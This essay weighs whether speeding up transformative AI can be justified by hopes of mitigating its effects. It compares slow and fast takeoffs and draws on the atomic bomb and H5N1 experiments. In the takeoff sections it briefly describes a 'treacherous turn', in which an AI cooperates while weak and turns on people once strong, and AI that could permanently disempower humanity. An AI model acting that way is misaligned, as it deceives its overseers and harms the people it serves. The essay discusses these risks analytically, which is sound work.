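# Whether hastening transformative AI can be justified by the hope of softening its effects, in slow and fast takeoffs

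## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive or how quickly change would follow. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, considered both unknowns in a footnote to the company's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The post used AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. AGI could arrive soon or far in the future, and the "takeoff" from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought "the safest quadrant" of these four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

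| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AGI arrives soon, and years or decades pass before AI is far beyond human ability (OpenAI's "safest quadrant") | AGI arrives soon, and AI far beyond human ability follows within months, weeks or days |
| **Long timeline** | AGI arrives late, and years or decades of adjustment still follow | AGI arrives late, and the rest happens within months or less |

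A long wait followed by a slow takeoff (the bottom left cell) gives people as much time during the takeoff as a short wait followed by a slow takeoff, and more time before it. If only time mattered, it should be the safest of the four scenarios. Altman's preference for a short timeline makes sense only if a short timeline has some other advantage. He named two: easier coordination and a smaller "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could produce a sudden jump in capability.

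In the same post, OpenAI promised to "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who believe this would normally want AI later or never, but they might favor hastening it if they hope for mitigation, that is, if they think an earlier arrival might leave people better placed to soften its effects. Hastening means making AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would, so working on AI without changing its arrival date is not hastening.

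In the 2023 post, Altman also called for independent audits and expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical junctures. His recent statements put much more emphasis on such caution. In September 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*, he backed "pacing" AI development, which he distinguished from stopping it, and accepted slower progress in return for better safety measures. On 30 November he asked for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Hours earlier Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had called for a "speed limit" and delayed the training of his company's next model by at least six weeks. None of this strictly contradicts the footnote, since a person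 can consistently favour going fast early and slowly late, but that position depends on recognising when to slow down.

### Speed and continuity

A timeline is the period from now until AI reaches roughly human-level ability, and takeoff is the period from then until AI far exceeds human ability. If AI reached the first level in 2029 and the second in 2045, the timeline would be short and the takeoff slow. If it reached the first in 2070 and the second six weeks later, the timeline would be long and the takeoff fast.

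People often confuse the speed of a takeoff with its continuity. A takeoff is continuous if capability rises through the intermediate levels, and discontinuous if it jumps past them. A slow or fast takeoff can be either. In a slow, continuous takeoff, AI systems might pull a little further ahead of human experts each year for twenty-five years. In a slow, discontinuous one, a training method might turn a human-level system into the world's best scientist in a week, after which progress stalls for fifteen years while chip factories catch up.

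Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, gave an example of a fast, discontinuous takeoff in a reply to fellow researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone dies within the same three seconds.

It is easy to overlook that a takeoff can be both fast and continuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this case to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps in height but is too steep to ski down safely. Tom Davidson built a computer model of takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He assumed that capability rises smoothly, yet in the fastest tenth of the model's runs, AI goes from being able to take over 20% of cognitive work to all of it in about ten months or less.

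Continuity matters for mitigation because it makes today's systems a useful guide to later ones. Speed determines whether people have time to apply what they learn. OpenAI's plan to release weaker versions and learn from them therefore depends on a takeoff that is continuous enough for the lessons to stay relevant and slow enough for people to use them in time.

### Three measures of takeoff speed

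The simplest measure of takeoff speed is elapsed time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure the time from the first near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for decades or centuries and "fast" for minutes to days, so he would call a two-year takeoff moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it slow.

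The bigger problem is that both ends of the interval are unclear. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer a second endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work, which could come years after the first if factories and laws cause delays. Altman's 2023 footnote starts counting from the first AGI, but in a 2025 blog post, quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, he declared that the takeoff had already started, so he was presumably counting from an earlier point. Measuring from human-level AI also leaves out the effects that weaker systems have before then.

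Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that doesn't require defining "human-level". In Kokotajlo's wording for the research group AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. The world economy now grows at roughly 3%. A slow takeoff therefore includes a period of growth that is extraordinary by today's standards before growth becomes far more extreme.

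This measure has the advantage that it can be applied to the past. Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, where the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because each doubling of output from 1100 to 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before, according to figures in Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*. By Christiano's test the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, which suggests that a "slow" takeoff need not be gentle.

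The weakness is that output is an effect of technology, and effects can arrive late and all at once. Suppose the world's non-AI output is $100 trillion a year and, for simplicity, doesn't grow. AI output starts tiny and grows fivefold every year. The table starts when AI output reaches $64 billion.

| Year | AI output ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
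| 1 | 0.06 | 100.1 | – |
| 2 | 0.3 | 100.3 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 101.6 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 8 | 108 | 6% |
| 5 | 40 | 140 | 30% |
| 6 | 200 | 300 | 114% |

Output more than doubles between years 5 and 6, after rising by only 40% over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. Yet the technology improved at a constant rate throughout. For most of that time its contribution was too small to stand out against the rest of the economy, so an observer who watched only GDP would learn about such a takeoff near its end. If AI output had tripled each year instead, the economy would have come very close to doubling in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The ordinary growth that the example ignores would have made up the difference, and the takeoff would have counted as slow.

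Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" for this reason, and either can be faster than the other. If regulation and safety concerns limit the use of an advanced AI and ease only over decades, a fast rise in capability has a slow effect. Physical shortages can also limit output. In his model, an unlimited supply of machine thinking raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. In Yudkowsky's scenario, output never doubles within a year, so Christiano's test cannot classify the fastest takeoff anyone has described.

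Davidson therefore prefers to measure capability. He takes all cognitive tasks, meaning any part of work that a person could in principle do remotely or that happens in the brain, and weights each by what people earned from it in 2020. His takeoff runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that the necessary workplace changes would be profitable and that organisations could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people who do those tasks.

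He admits that the 20% figure is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes such as automated driving could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. At 20%, the stakes are large but AI has not yet had that effect. World GDP is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so 20% of that labour is worth about $10 trillion a year. In the median run of his model, going from 20% to 100% takes about three years.

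This measure is hard to take. No statistical office counts the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, and new tasks keep appearing that were not on the 2020 list. Davidson's three years exclude the delays between building a system and putting it to use, because the measure counts tasks that AI could automate, whether or not it has.

Davidson's interval ends at about the point where Cotton-Barratt and Ord's begins. His three years cover the run-up to human-level AI, and his best guess for the next stretch, from there to superintelligence, is less than a year. His forecast is therefore a takeoff of years on his own measure and, quite possibly, a fast takeoff on theirs. OpenAI held a similar view in 2023, when it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly. The difference matters for the hope of mitigation because Davidson also thinks that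 AI able to do 100% of cognitive tasks could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. If he is right, most of the useful time comes before Cotton-Barratt and Ord's interval begins.

His run-up is also tied to the timeline, in two opposing ways. For a fixed amount of computing needed to train AGI, a slower takeoff goes with an earlier AGI, since useful weaker systems speed up the research that leads to it. But nobody knows how much computing is needed. If the amount is small, AGI comes sooner and the run-up is also faster, because developers can cover much of the distance by devoting more of the world's existing chips to a single training run. A short timeline might therefore accompany either kind of takeoff. Neither correlation shows what would happen if somebody deliberately shortened the timeline.

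### State risk and step risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and accumulates for as long as that condition lasts. McAleese's examples are asteroid strikes and nuclear war. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligent AI, and does not grow with the time the transition takes.

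With a state risk of 1% a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.99^12, or about 0.89, so the risk over the year is about 11%. Over two years it is about 21%. If a single step has an 11% chance of disaster, the risk is the same whether people take the step over a weekend or over a decade, unless they use the decade to make it safer.

State risk, then, gives a straightforward reason to hurry. If every month of takeoff carried the same 1% risk, for example from terrorists with half-understood AI systems, a three-month takeoff would carry a total risk of about 3% and a ten-year takeoff about 70%. Anyone who wants a slow takeoff must believe instead that most of the danger lies in the step and that time spent preparing shrinks it, or that the monthly risk falls as people learn. Similar arithmetic applies to the wait before AI arrives. A delay gives researchers longer to prepare for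 the step, but other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have removed keep accumulating. McAleese, using estimates by Ord, puts all natural risks to humanity's survival at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so the natural risk from a year's delay is about one in a million. The human-made risks are larger and much harder to estimate.

### What counts as mitigation

Mitigation covers anything that makes the effects of the technology less harmful. Five kinds come up repeatedly in the debate over haste:

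- Technical safety work aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they don't.
- Law can require things of developers that they might not do unprompted, such as submitting to an audit before a release or telling governments about very large training runs.
- Defences limit the damage from dangerous systems that somebody builds anyway, for instance by repairing weaknesses in software before an AI-assisted attacker finds them.
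- Social adaptation is the slower business of people, firms and institutions changing how they work, teach, hire and decide what to believe.
- Agreement among developers lets them slow down together at a dangerous point, where any one of them acting alone would fear losing its place to a rival.

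## The argument for hastening a technology in order to shape it

The kinds of mitigation just listed, such as government-mandated audits and safety research, don't require hastening AI. Anyone who wants to justify haste therefore has to show that it adds something. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to reconstruct the best case that OpenAI could make. They had no contact with the company's leaders, and neither fully accepted the argument, though they found it stronger than they had expected.

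Their version is specific to AI. In a form that also fits other technologies, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology will probably arrive anyway.
2. Hastening it provides a means of mitigation that waiting would not.
3. People will use that means, and it will work.
4. The benefit is larger than the cost of having less time to prepare.

The argument depends on the claim that the technology is coming anyway, because otherwise the surest way to avoid its harms would be not to build it. The claim would be weaker if rivals had given up or never started, or if governments could control a scarce input that every developer needs. It also matters when the technology would otherwise arrive. If a rival would finish ten years later, hastening brings the dangers forward by a decade, even though the technology was coming anyway. Hastening takes away almost no preparation time if the rival would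 finish a month later, but it probably doesn't achieve much either.

A critic could refute the claim that haste provides something extra by pointing to a safer way of getting the same help. For example, if safety researchers already had more AI systems than they could study, they would learn little from getting another one early.

The claim that people will use the means of shaping the technology, and that it will work, is a prediction about behaviour, often the hastener's own. Broken promises are evidence against it, as are promises too vague to break. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, called this a great start but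 asked who would decide whether the chance was better than even, and which projects counted as safety-conscious.

The company must also still be able to stop. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that AI agents had taken over much of the work of solving its researchers' technical problems, but that people still decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems. People need that authority for the plan to work, but having it is weak evidence of how they would use it with a competitor close behind.

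Hastening a technology can greatly reduce the time left to prepare for it. When Alexander wrote in 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus had recently moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander blamed OpenAI's advances for speeding up the field, though he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. Some of the change may also have come from forecasters learning that superintelligence had been closer all along, which haste didn't cause. Estimating how much time haste removes requires comparing the actual arrival date with the date on which the technology would otherwise have arrived, which nobody observes.

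### Three ways haste might help

People who defend haste have at least three different benefits in mind:

- **A smoother path.** If developers use new computing power and research ideas as soon as they can, no large overhang builds up.
- **Earlier learning.** Researchers, lawmakers and the public get weaker versions of the technology to study and react to while mistakes are still cheap.
- **Influence from being ahead.** A developer with a lead can slow down near the dangerous point without losing its place, or can set terms that others follow.

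A smoother path doesn't depend on the good character of the company hastening AI, because a reckless company would use up spare computing power just as well as a careful one. But the benefit of gaining influence over the technology depends on the company's intentions, since it could also use its lead to sell more products.

Hastening AI gives people more time to learn from useful systems only if it brings those systems forward by more than it brings forward dangerous ones. Suppose that AI would be advanced enough to teach useful lessons in 2030 and dangerous in 2036, giving people six years to learn. If a company brings both dates forward by two years, people still have six years to learn, but they lose two years in which they could have prepared in other ways.

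Alexander made a related criticism of OpenAI's plan to help society adapt through gradual releases. A company that took this reason seriously would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. The wish to learn from each system is a good reason to release systems one at a time, but a poor reason to shorten the gaps between them.

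The benefits can also conflict. A developer can protect its lead by keeping a system secret, but the public can't adapt to a system it doesn't know about. Releasing the system helps the public adapt but also shows rivals what is possible. Hadshar and Lintz give a reason to release anyway, which is that if the leader withholds a system, somebody else may release a similar one later, and the world then experiences a larger jump. That may well be right, but a developer who acts on it gives up some of the advantage of being ahead, so it can't count the full value of both benefits.

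### Motives, and the difference between hastening and taking part

A developer's motive doesn't settle whether the argument is sound. A company that hastens AI purely for profit might accidentally leave the world safer, and a sincere company might be wrong. Alexander raised the possibility that OpenAI is a normal corporation that publishes reassuring statements to defuse criticism. Even if so, AI might be coming anyway, and a smoother path might be safer.

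The developer's motive does matter for predicting whether it will use its means of mitigation. The plan requires a company to go fast while its products are fairly harmless and to hold back when they are most powerful, which is probably also when they are most profitable. A company that wanted the money all along would find a reason to continue. A company with other motives might also continue, after years of hiring people who like building things quickly.

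Taking part in development is easier to defend than hastening it. A safety researcher who joins a leading AI company may not change when transformative AI arrives, and needs only to show that she does more good inside the company than outside. Similarly, "If we don't build it, someone else will" is a reason to think that abstaining won't prevent the technology, and perhaps a reason to join in at the existing pace, but not a reason to speed up. To justify speeding up, someone has to show that the earlier date is itself useful, or at least acceptable for the sake of something else.

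Taking part in a technology's development and hastening it are hard to separate in practice. A talented engineer who joins only to take part may still speed the project up, and a company that only wants to keep pace with its rivals can make them hurry.

### A calculation with two worlds

In the comments under Hadshar and Lintz's post, a reader objected that a company can't just choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and a company can at most bring AI forward somewhat. The reply conceded this. A company therefore has to decide whether to accelerate AI without knowing whether takeoff will be slow or fast.

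The same comments contain a numerical example with two possible worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and it is hard to make AI do what people intend. Humanity's chance of survival there is 1% if companies don't accelerate and 0% if they do. In the other, which we can call the slow world, overhangs strongly influence progress and the safety problem is "just tricky". Acceleration there raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%.

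If both worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. But acceleration wins even if the slow world is very unlikely. Let *p* be the probability of the slow world. Accelerating gains 45 percentage points with probability *p* and loses 1 point with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile if

45*p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/46, or about 2%.

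If these numbers are right, someone who is 97% sure of the fast world should therefore still accelerate. Suppose instead that acceleration loses 10 points in the fast world and gains 5 in the slow one. The condition becomes 5*p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), so the slow world has to be more than two-thirds likely. In general, if acceleration loses *L* points in the fast world and gains *G* in the slow one, the probability of the slow world has to exceed *L*/(*L* + *G*).

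| Points lost in the fast world | Points gained in the slow world | Haste wins if the slow world is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |

All of these payoffs are invented, and the result depends on them. Two people who agree on the likely speed of takeoff can reach opposite conclusions if they choose different payoffs.

The original numbers favour haste for two reasons. First, people's chances in the fast world are so poor that haste can reduce them by only one percentage point. If careful preparation could give people a 30% chance there, haste could reduce it by as much as 30 points. Second, the slow world is also nearly hopeless unless companies accelerate, which is strange, because a slow takeoff is supposed to be safer. Anyone who enters a 45-point gain from haste already assumes that it gives people a powerful way to mitigate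 the effects and that they will use it well, so the calculation can't be evidence for either claim.

The example also links takeoff speed to the difficulty of the safety problem, although a takeoff could be slow and the problem still hard. And it treats *p* as fixed, while those who hope for a smoother path think that haste changes *p* by making a slow takeoff more likely. They would need one value of *p* if companies accelerate and another if companies wait.

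### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what it could lead to. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take an interest in the reaction. They warned in their letter (Carnegie Endowment, 2005) that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped the sale of uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

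Their reasoning fits the four premises well. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, so a bomb seemed likely to come anyway, and from Germany, the worst possible source. An Allied bomb would provide a deterrent, which waiting would not. In the memorandum that began the British programme, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote that the most effective reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), they wanted production to start quickly even if nobody intended to attack with the bomb.

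The letter alone did little. A badly run committee with few resources managed the American programme in its early years. British results and a visit by the physicist Mark Oliphant, who came to find out why the Americans had ignored those results, then led to a much larger effort. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the three before.

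The scientists certainly hastened the bomb, but it is hard to know by how much. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, thinks it plausible that they brought it forward by perhaps a decade, since the United States would have found the cost harder to justify in peacetime. According to *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, the bomb would have come several years later without the Manhattan Project, and several countries would then probably have built it at about the same time. On that view, hastening the bomb also gave the United States a temporary monopoly.

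The danger that justified the hurry turned out not to exist. Belfield recounts that Hitler decided against a bomb programme in June 1942, partly because his advisers thought it would take three or four years and come too late for the war. The Allies achieved their first chain reaction six months later, in Chicago, without knowing of his decision. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

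Ord nevertheless thinks it was reasonable to race, given what the scientists knew. Germany had made an early political commitment and had enough industry to build a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the Manhattan Project. He adds that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, so racing probably made a German bomb a little more likely.

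Both judgements seem right. People can make a sensible decision on a premise that turns out to be false. But the people in this case could check their premise, and the stakes justified a great deal of checking. Belfield draws the same lesson for AI, that anyone considering a race should first find out whether the opponent is racing.

#### What happened when the reason disappeared

In late 1944, members of an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. The New York Review of Books reports that this news made Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, decide to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail.

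Rotblat explained why he left in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He had been shocked in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Many of his colleagues had joined mainly because of Germany, so he wondered why they didn't leave too. He found that the most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

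This counts against any plan to go fast now and stop when the situation changes. The project carried on after the situation changed, even though the evidence of the change was about as clear as wartime intelligence ever gets. The scientists who stayed weren't obviously wicked or stupid, but they had interesting work and a new reason to finish it that sounded nearly as good as the old one.

The scientists' efforts to influence the use of the bomb also failed. In *The Franck Report* of 11 June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason to build the bomb so quickly. They now proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that countries needed for an agreement on nuclear weapons.

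Franck and colleagues argued that even if such an agreement was impossible and an arms race inevitable, the United States should delay the race and extend its lead, because an early demonstration would only make other countries hurry. They estimated that rivals might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with much help from its spies in the Manhattan Project.

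A panel of senior project scientists disagreed with the proposal, concluding that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. Groves held the petition until about 1 August, and it never reached the president. Ord notes that Roosevelt had deliberately kept the scientists out of policy from the beginning. Being ahead gave the American government influence, but the scientists who had pressed for haste got very little of it.

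#### The failed plan for international control

In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected to penalties that it couldn't veto. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

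Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, though it can be "tenuous and cynical", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Belfield blames the plan's failure on American lack of interest as well as Stalin's distrust, and wonders what would have happened if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, when international control might have had a better chance.

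That is speculation, and an agreement might have been harder to reach among several countries with new bombs in the mid-1950s than between two. Still, hastening a technology changes who will be in power when it arrives, and this drawback is easy to miss. The scientists could estimate how long separating enough uranium would take, but they had no comparable way to estimate whether 1945 was a good year to introduce the bomb to world politics.

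Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had foresight and some notable successes, but that their efforts did not obviously do good overall. He also cautions against treating the case as a direct guide to AI, which is not a weapon and is not arriving during a total war.

### The H5N1 experiments

Some virologists have made a similar argument about a danger that might arise naturally. By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research.

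Their defenders argued that a virus like this might evolve anyway. If scientists made one first, they could tell health workers which genetic changes to look for in birds, test existing drugs and vaccines, and persuade governments to take the threat seriously. Anthony Fauci, Gary Nabel and Francis Collins of the US National Institutes of Health argued along these lines in "A flu virus risk worth taking", a *Washington Post* article from December 2011.

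This is an unusually pure example of the argument for learning earlier. It also has an advantage over the argument for hastening AI, because the rest of the world gets the lesson without the danger as long as nothing escapes from the laboratory. A company that learns by releasing an AI system to millions of people has no laboratory walls between the system and the public.

Critics disputed every step of this argument. Nobody knew whether H5N1 would ever evolve to spread between people in nature, or whether it would do so through the same changes. By the end of 2025 the virus had spread through dairy herds in the United States and infected dozens of people there, but health authorities had found no sustained transmission from person to person. Such transmission could still emerge, but the claim that it would have happened anyway remains a guess.

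Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), doubted that the experiments provided much that safer research could not. They argued that a genetic change can have different effects in different strains, and that surveillance of animal viruses was too patchy for a list of warning signs to be of much use. They also estimated the risk of accidents. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance per year of an accidental infection, ten laboratories working for ten years have a 1 − 0.998^100, or roughly 18%, chance of at least one. Most such infections might not spread, but one that did could start a pandemic.

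Fouchier replied in 2015 that general accident figures ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He calculated that research like his would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. When experts disagree by this much, the result of weighing risks against benefits depends mostly on which risk estimate the analyst starts with. An error in the model of how accidents happen is also far more likely than one in 33 billion, so there is little reason to trust the low estimate as a literal probability.

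Governments and scientists paused the work more than once. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details from papers on the work. The next month flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted about a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them that spring and summer. In February 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special funding review for experiments that would make H5N1 transmissible between mammals.

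In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted this pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the risks and benefits of such experiments, including those on other potential pandemic pathogens, before funding them. In May 2024 the White House issued broader rules, due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before they took effect, President Trump ordered a new pause on federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

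The pauses were possible largely because a few public funders paid for most of the work, and a laboratory that stopped lost time and prestige but no customers. Even so, the government was slow to work out how to oversee scientists who had created a danger early in order to prepare for it. The first special review came more than a year after the two teams announced their results, and officials were rewriting the rules again in 2025.

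## What a slow and a fast takeoff leave time to mitigate

American officials took more than a year to set up their first special review of the H5N1 experiments. A similar delay would be a minor problem in a takeoff that lasted a decade, but in a six-month takeoff the review would start after the takeoff had ended. Whether hastening AI can help people soften its effects therefore depends on how long each kind of mitigation takes and how much of it they can finish before takeoff begins.

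| Kind of mitigation | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety work | Researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and correct their methods | Methods have to work on systems that nobody has had time to study |
| Public attention | Visible effects can bring in voters, money and new researchers | Most people find out late |
| Law | Legislatures can pass new laws and amend them | Only existing laws and powers are likely to matter |
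| Defences | Defenders can repair weaknesses between one generation of AI and the next | Defences have to be in place beforehand |
| Social adaptation | Firms, schools and families have some time to adjust | They have almost none |
| Agreement among developers | There is time to negotiate, but probably with more parties | There are fewer parties, but little time and poor information about rivals |

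### Why a slow takeoff looks safer

Nobody knows exactly what form human-level AI will take, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord worry that today's safety research may not help with the problem people eventually face. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have a period when they understood the threat much better, which could make their work several times more valuable.

In a fast takeoff this period is short. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson described a scenario in which AI takes over all the research at a leading company and software improves ten times faster than before. One year would then bring ten years of gains in training efficiency, which at the previous decade's rate would make training about 10,000 times more efficient. He compared this to going from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, almost to GPT-4 within a year, except that the starting point would already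 match the best human researchers. Extremely dangerous capabilities might also appear just as people lost the ability to understand and supervise what the systems were doing.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give even more weight to public attention. They find it easy to imagine that in a slow takeoff, support for safety work would match or exceed support for work on climate change, because people would see the problem as imminent. The total amount of safety work might then grow by a factor of hundreds. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, since one experiment often depends on the result of another, so a hundred times as many researchers won't finish it a hundred times faster. They expect the quantity of good work to outweigh this limit, and a slower takeoff also leaves time for longer sequences.

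The factor of hundreds is a guess, and attention doesn't reliably turn into useful work. Yudkowsky's example is Covid, which everybody noticed. Governments still let regulators work at their usual pace, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once most of their own people had access to doses. Concern about biased algorithms spread through computer science in roughly five years, but it arguably hasn't produced anything like the settled rules engineers follow when building bridges.

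A slow takeoff would also probably leave several developers with powerful AI, because companies would license their systems and rivals would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure whether this is good overall. It would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one, at least for a while, and offer some protection against a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people when it is strong enough to win.

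### Push for one, prepare for the other

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore conclude that people who can influence the speed of takeoff should push for a slow one. But they think safety researchers should mostly work on the problems of a fast one, because so few other people will have time to.

The two views are compatible because they apply to different decisions. A government that funds one approach to AI over another may change the probability of a fast takeoff, so it shouldn't treat a fast takeoff as given. A researcher choosing between technical problems barely affects that probability, so she may as well assume she is in the world where her work matters most.

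If nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, it is reasonable to suppose that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of an extra year of research is then inversely proportional to how much others do. Suppose that a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much safety work as a fast one, and that the chance of a fast takeoff is only 10%. The expected value of an extra year's work is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if it is aimed at the fast case, and 0.9 × 1/100 = 0.009 if it is aimed at the slow case. In this example, aiming at the fast case is about eleven times better, even though a fast takeoff is unlikely.

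One could resist this by being more pessimistic. If the problem is so hard that the little work possible in a fast takeoff could not solve it, slightly more work would be wasted. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's article raised this point, and the reply was that pessimism should shift the balance only modestly, because none of the existing arguments about the problem's difficulty is very robust. That seems fair as long as the same limit applies to optimism.

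The calculation also treats early and late research as interchangeable, which understates the value of early work in a slow takeoff. If somebody proved today that the current approach to AI can never be safe, the many researchers who join later could avoid wasting years on it. Ideas also take time to spread, because people have to test them, write textbooks and persuade sceptics, and more money can only partly speed this up.

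Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that, given their first conclusion, people should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand may also have difficulty redesigning itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. They also worry that safety researchers who keep talking about the power of self-improving AI could encourage somebody to build it.

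Their reasoning has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to hasten AI. Suppose that human-level AI would arrive in ten years and that somebody brings it forward by two. If takeoff then lasts fifteen years, people lose two of the twenty-five years they had for preparation, or 8%. If takeoff lasts three months, they lose almost 20%. Haste is most expensive in the fast case, where the work beforehand is nearly all the work there will be. (These percentages count every year equally, although later years may be worth more.)

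### How fast institutions can respond

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, so legislators added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for those models began in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimates that going from AI that automates coding to AI better than top human experts would take about 1.5 years. If the Commission proposed a law on the first day of that period and the process took as long as it did for those rules, the Commission could not start enforcing the law until nearly four years after the period ended.

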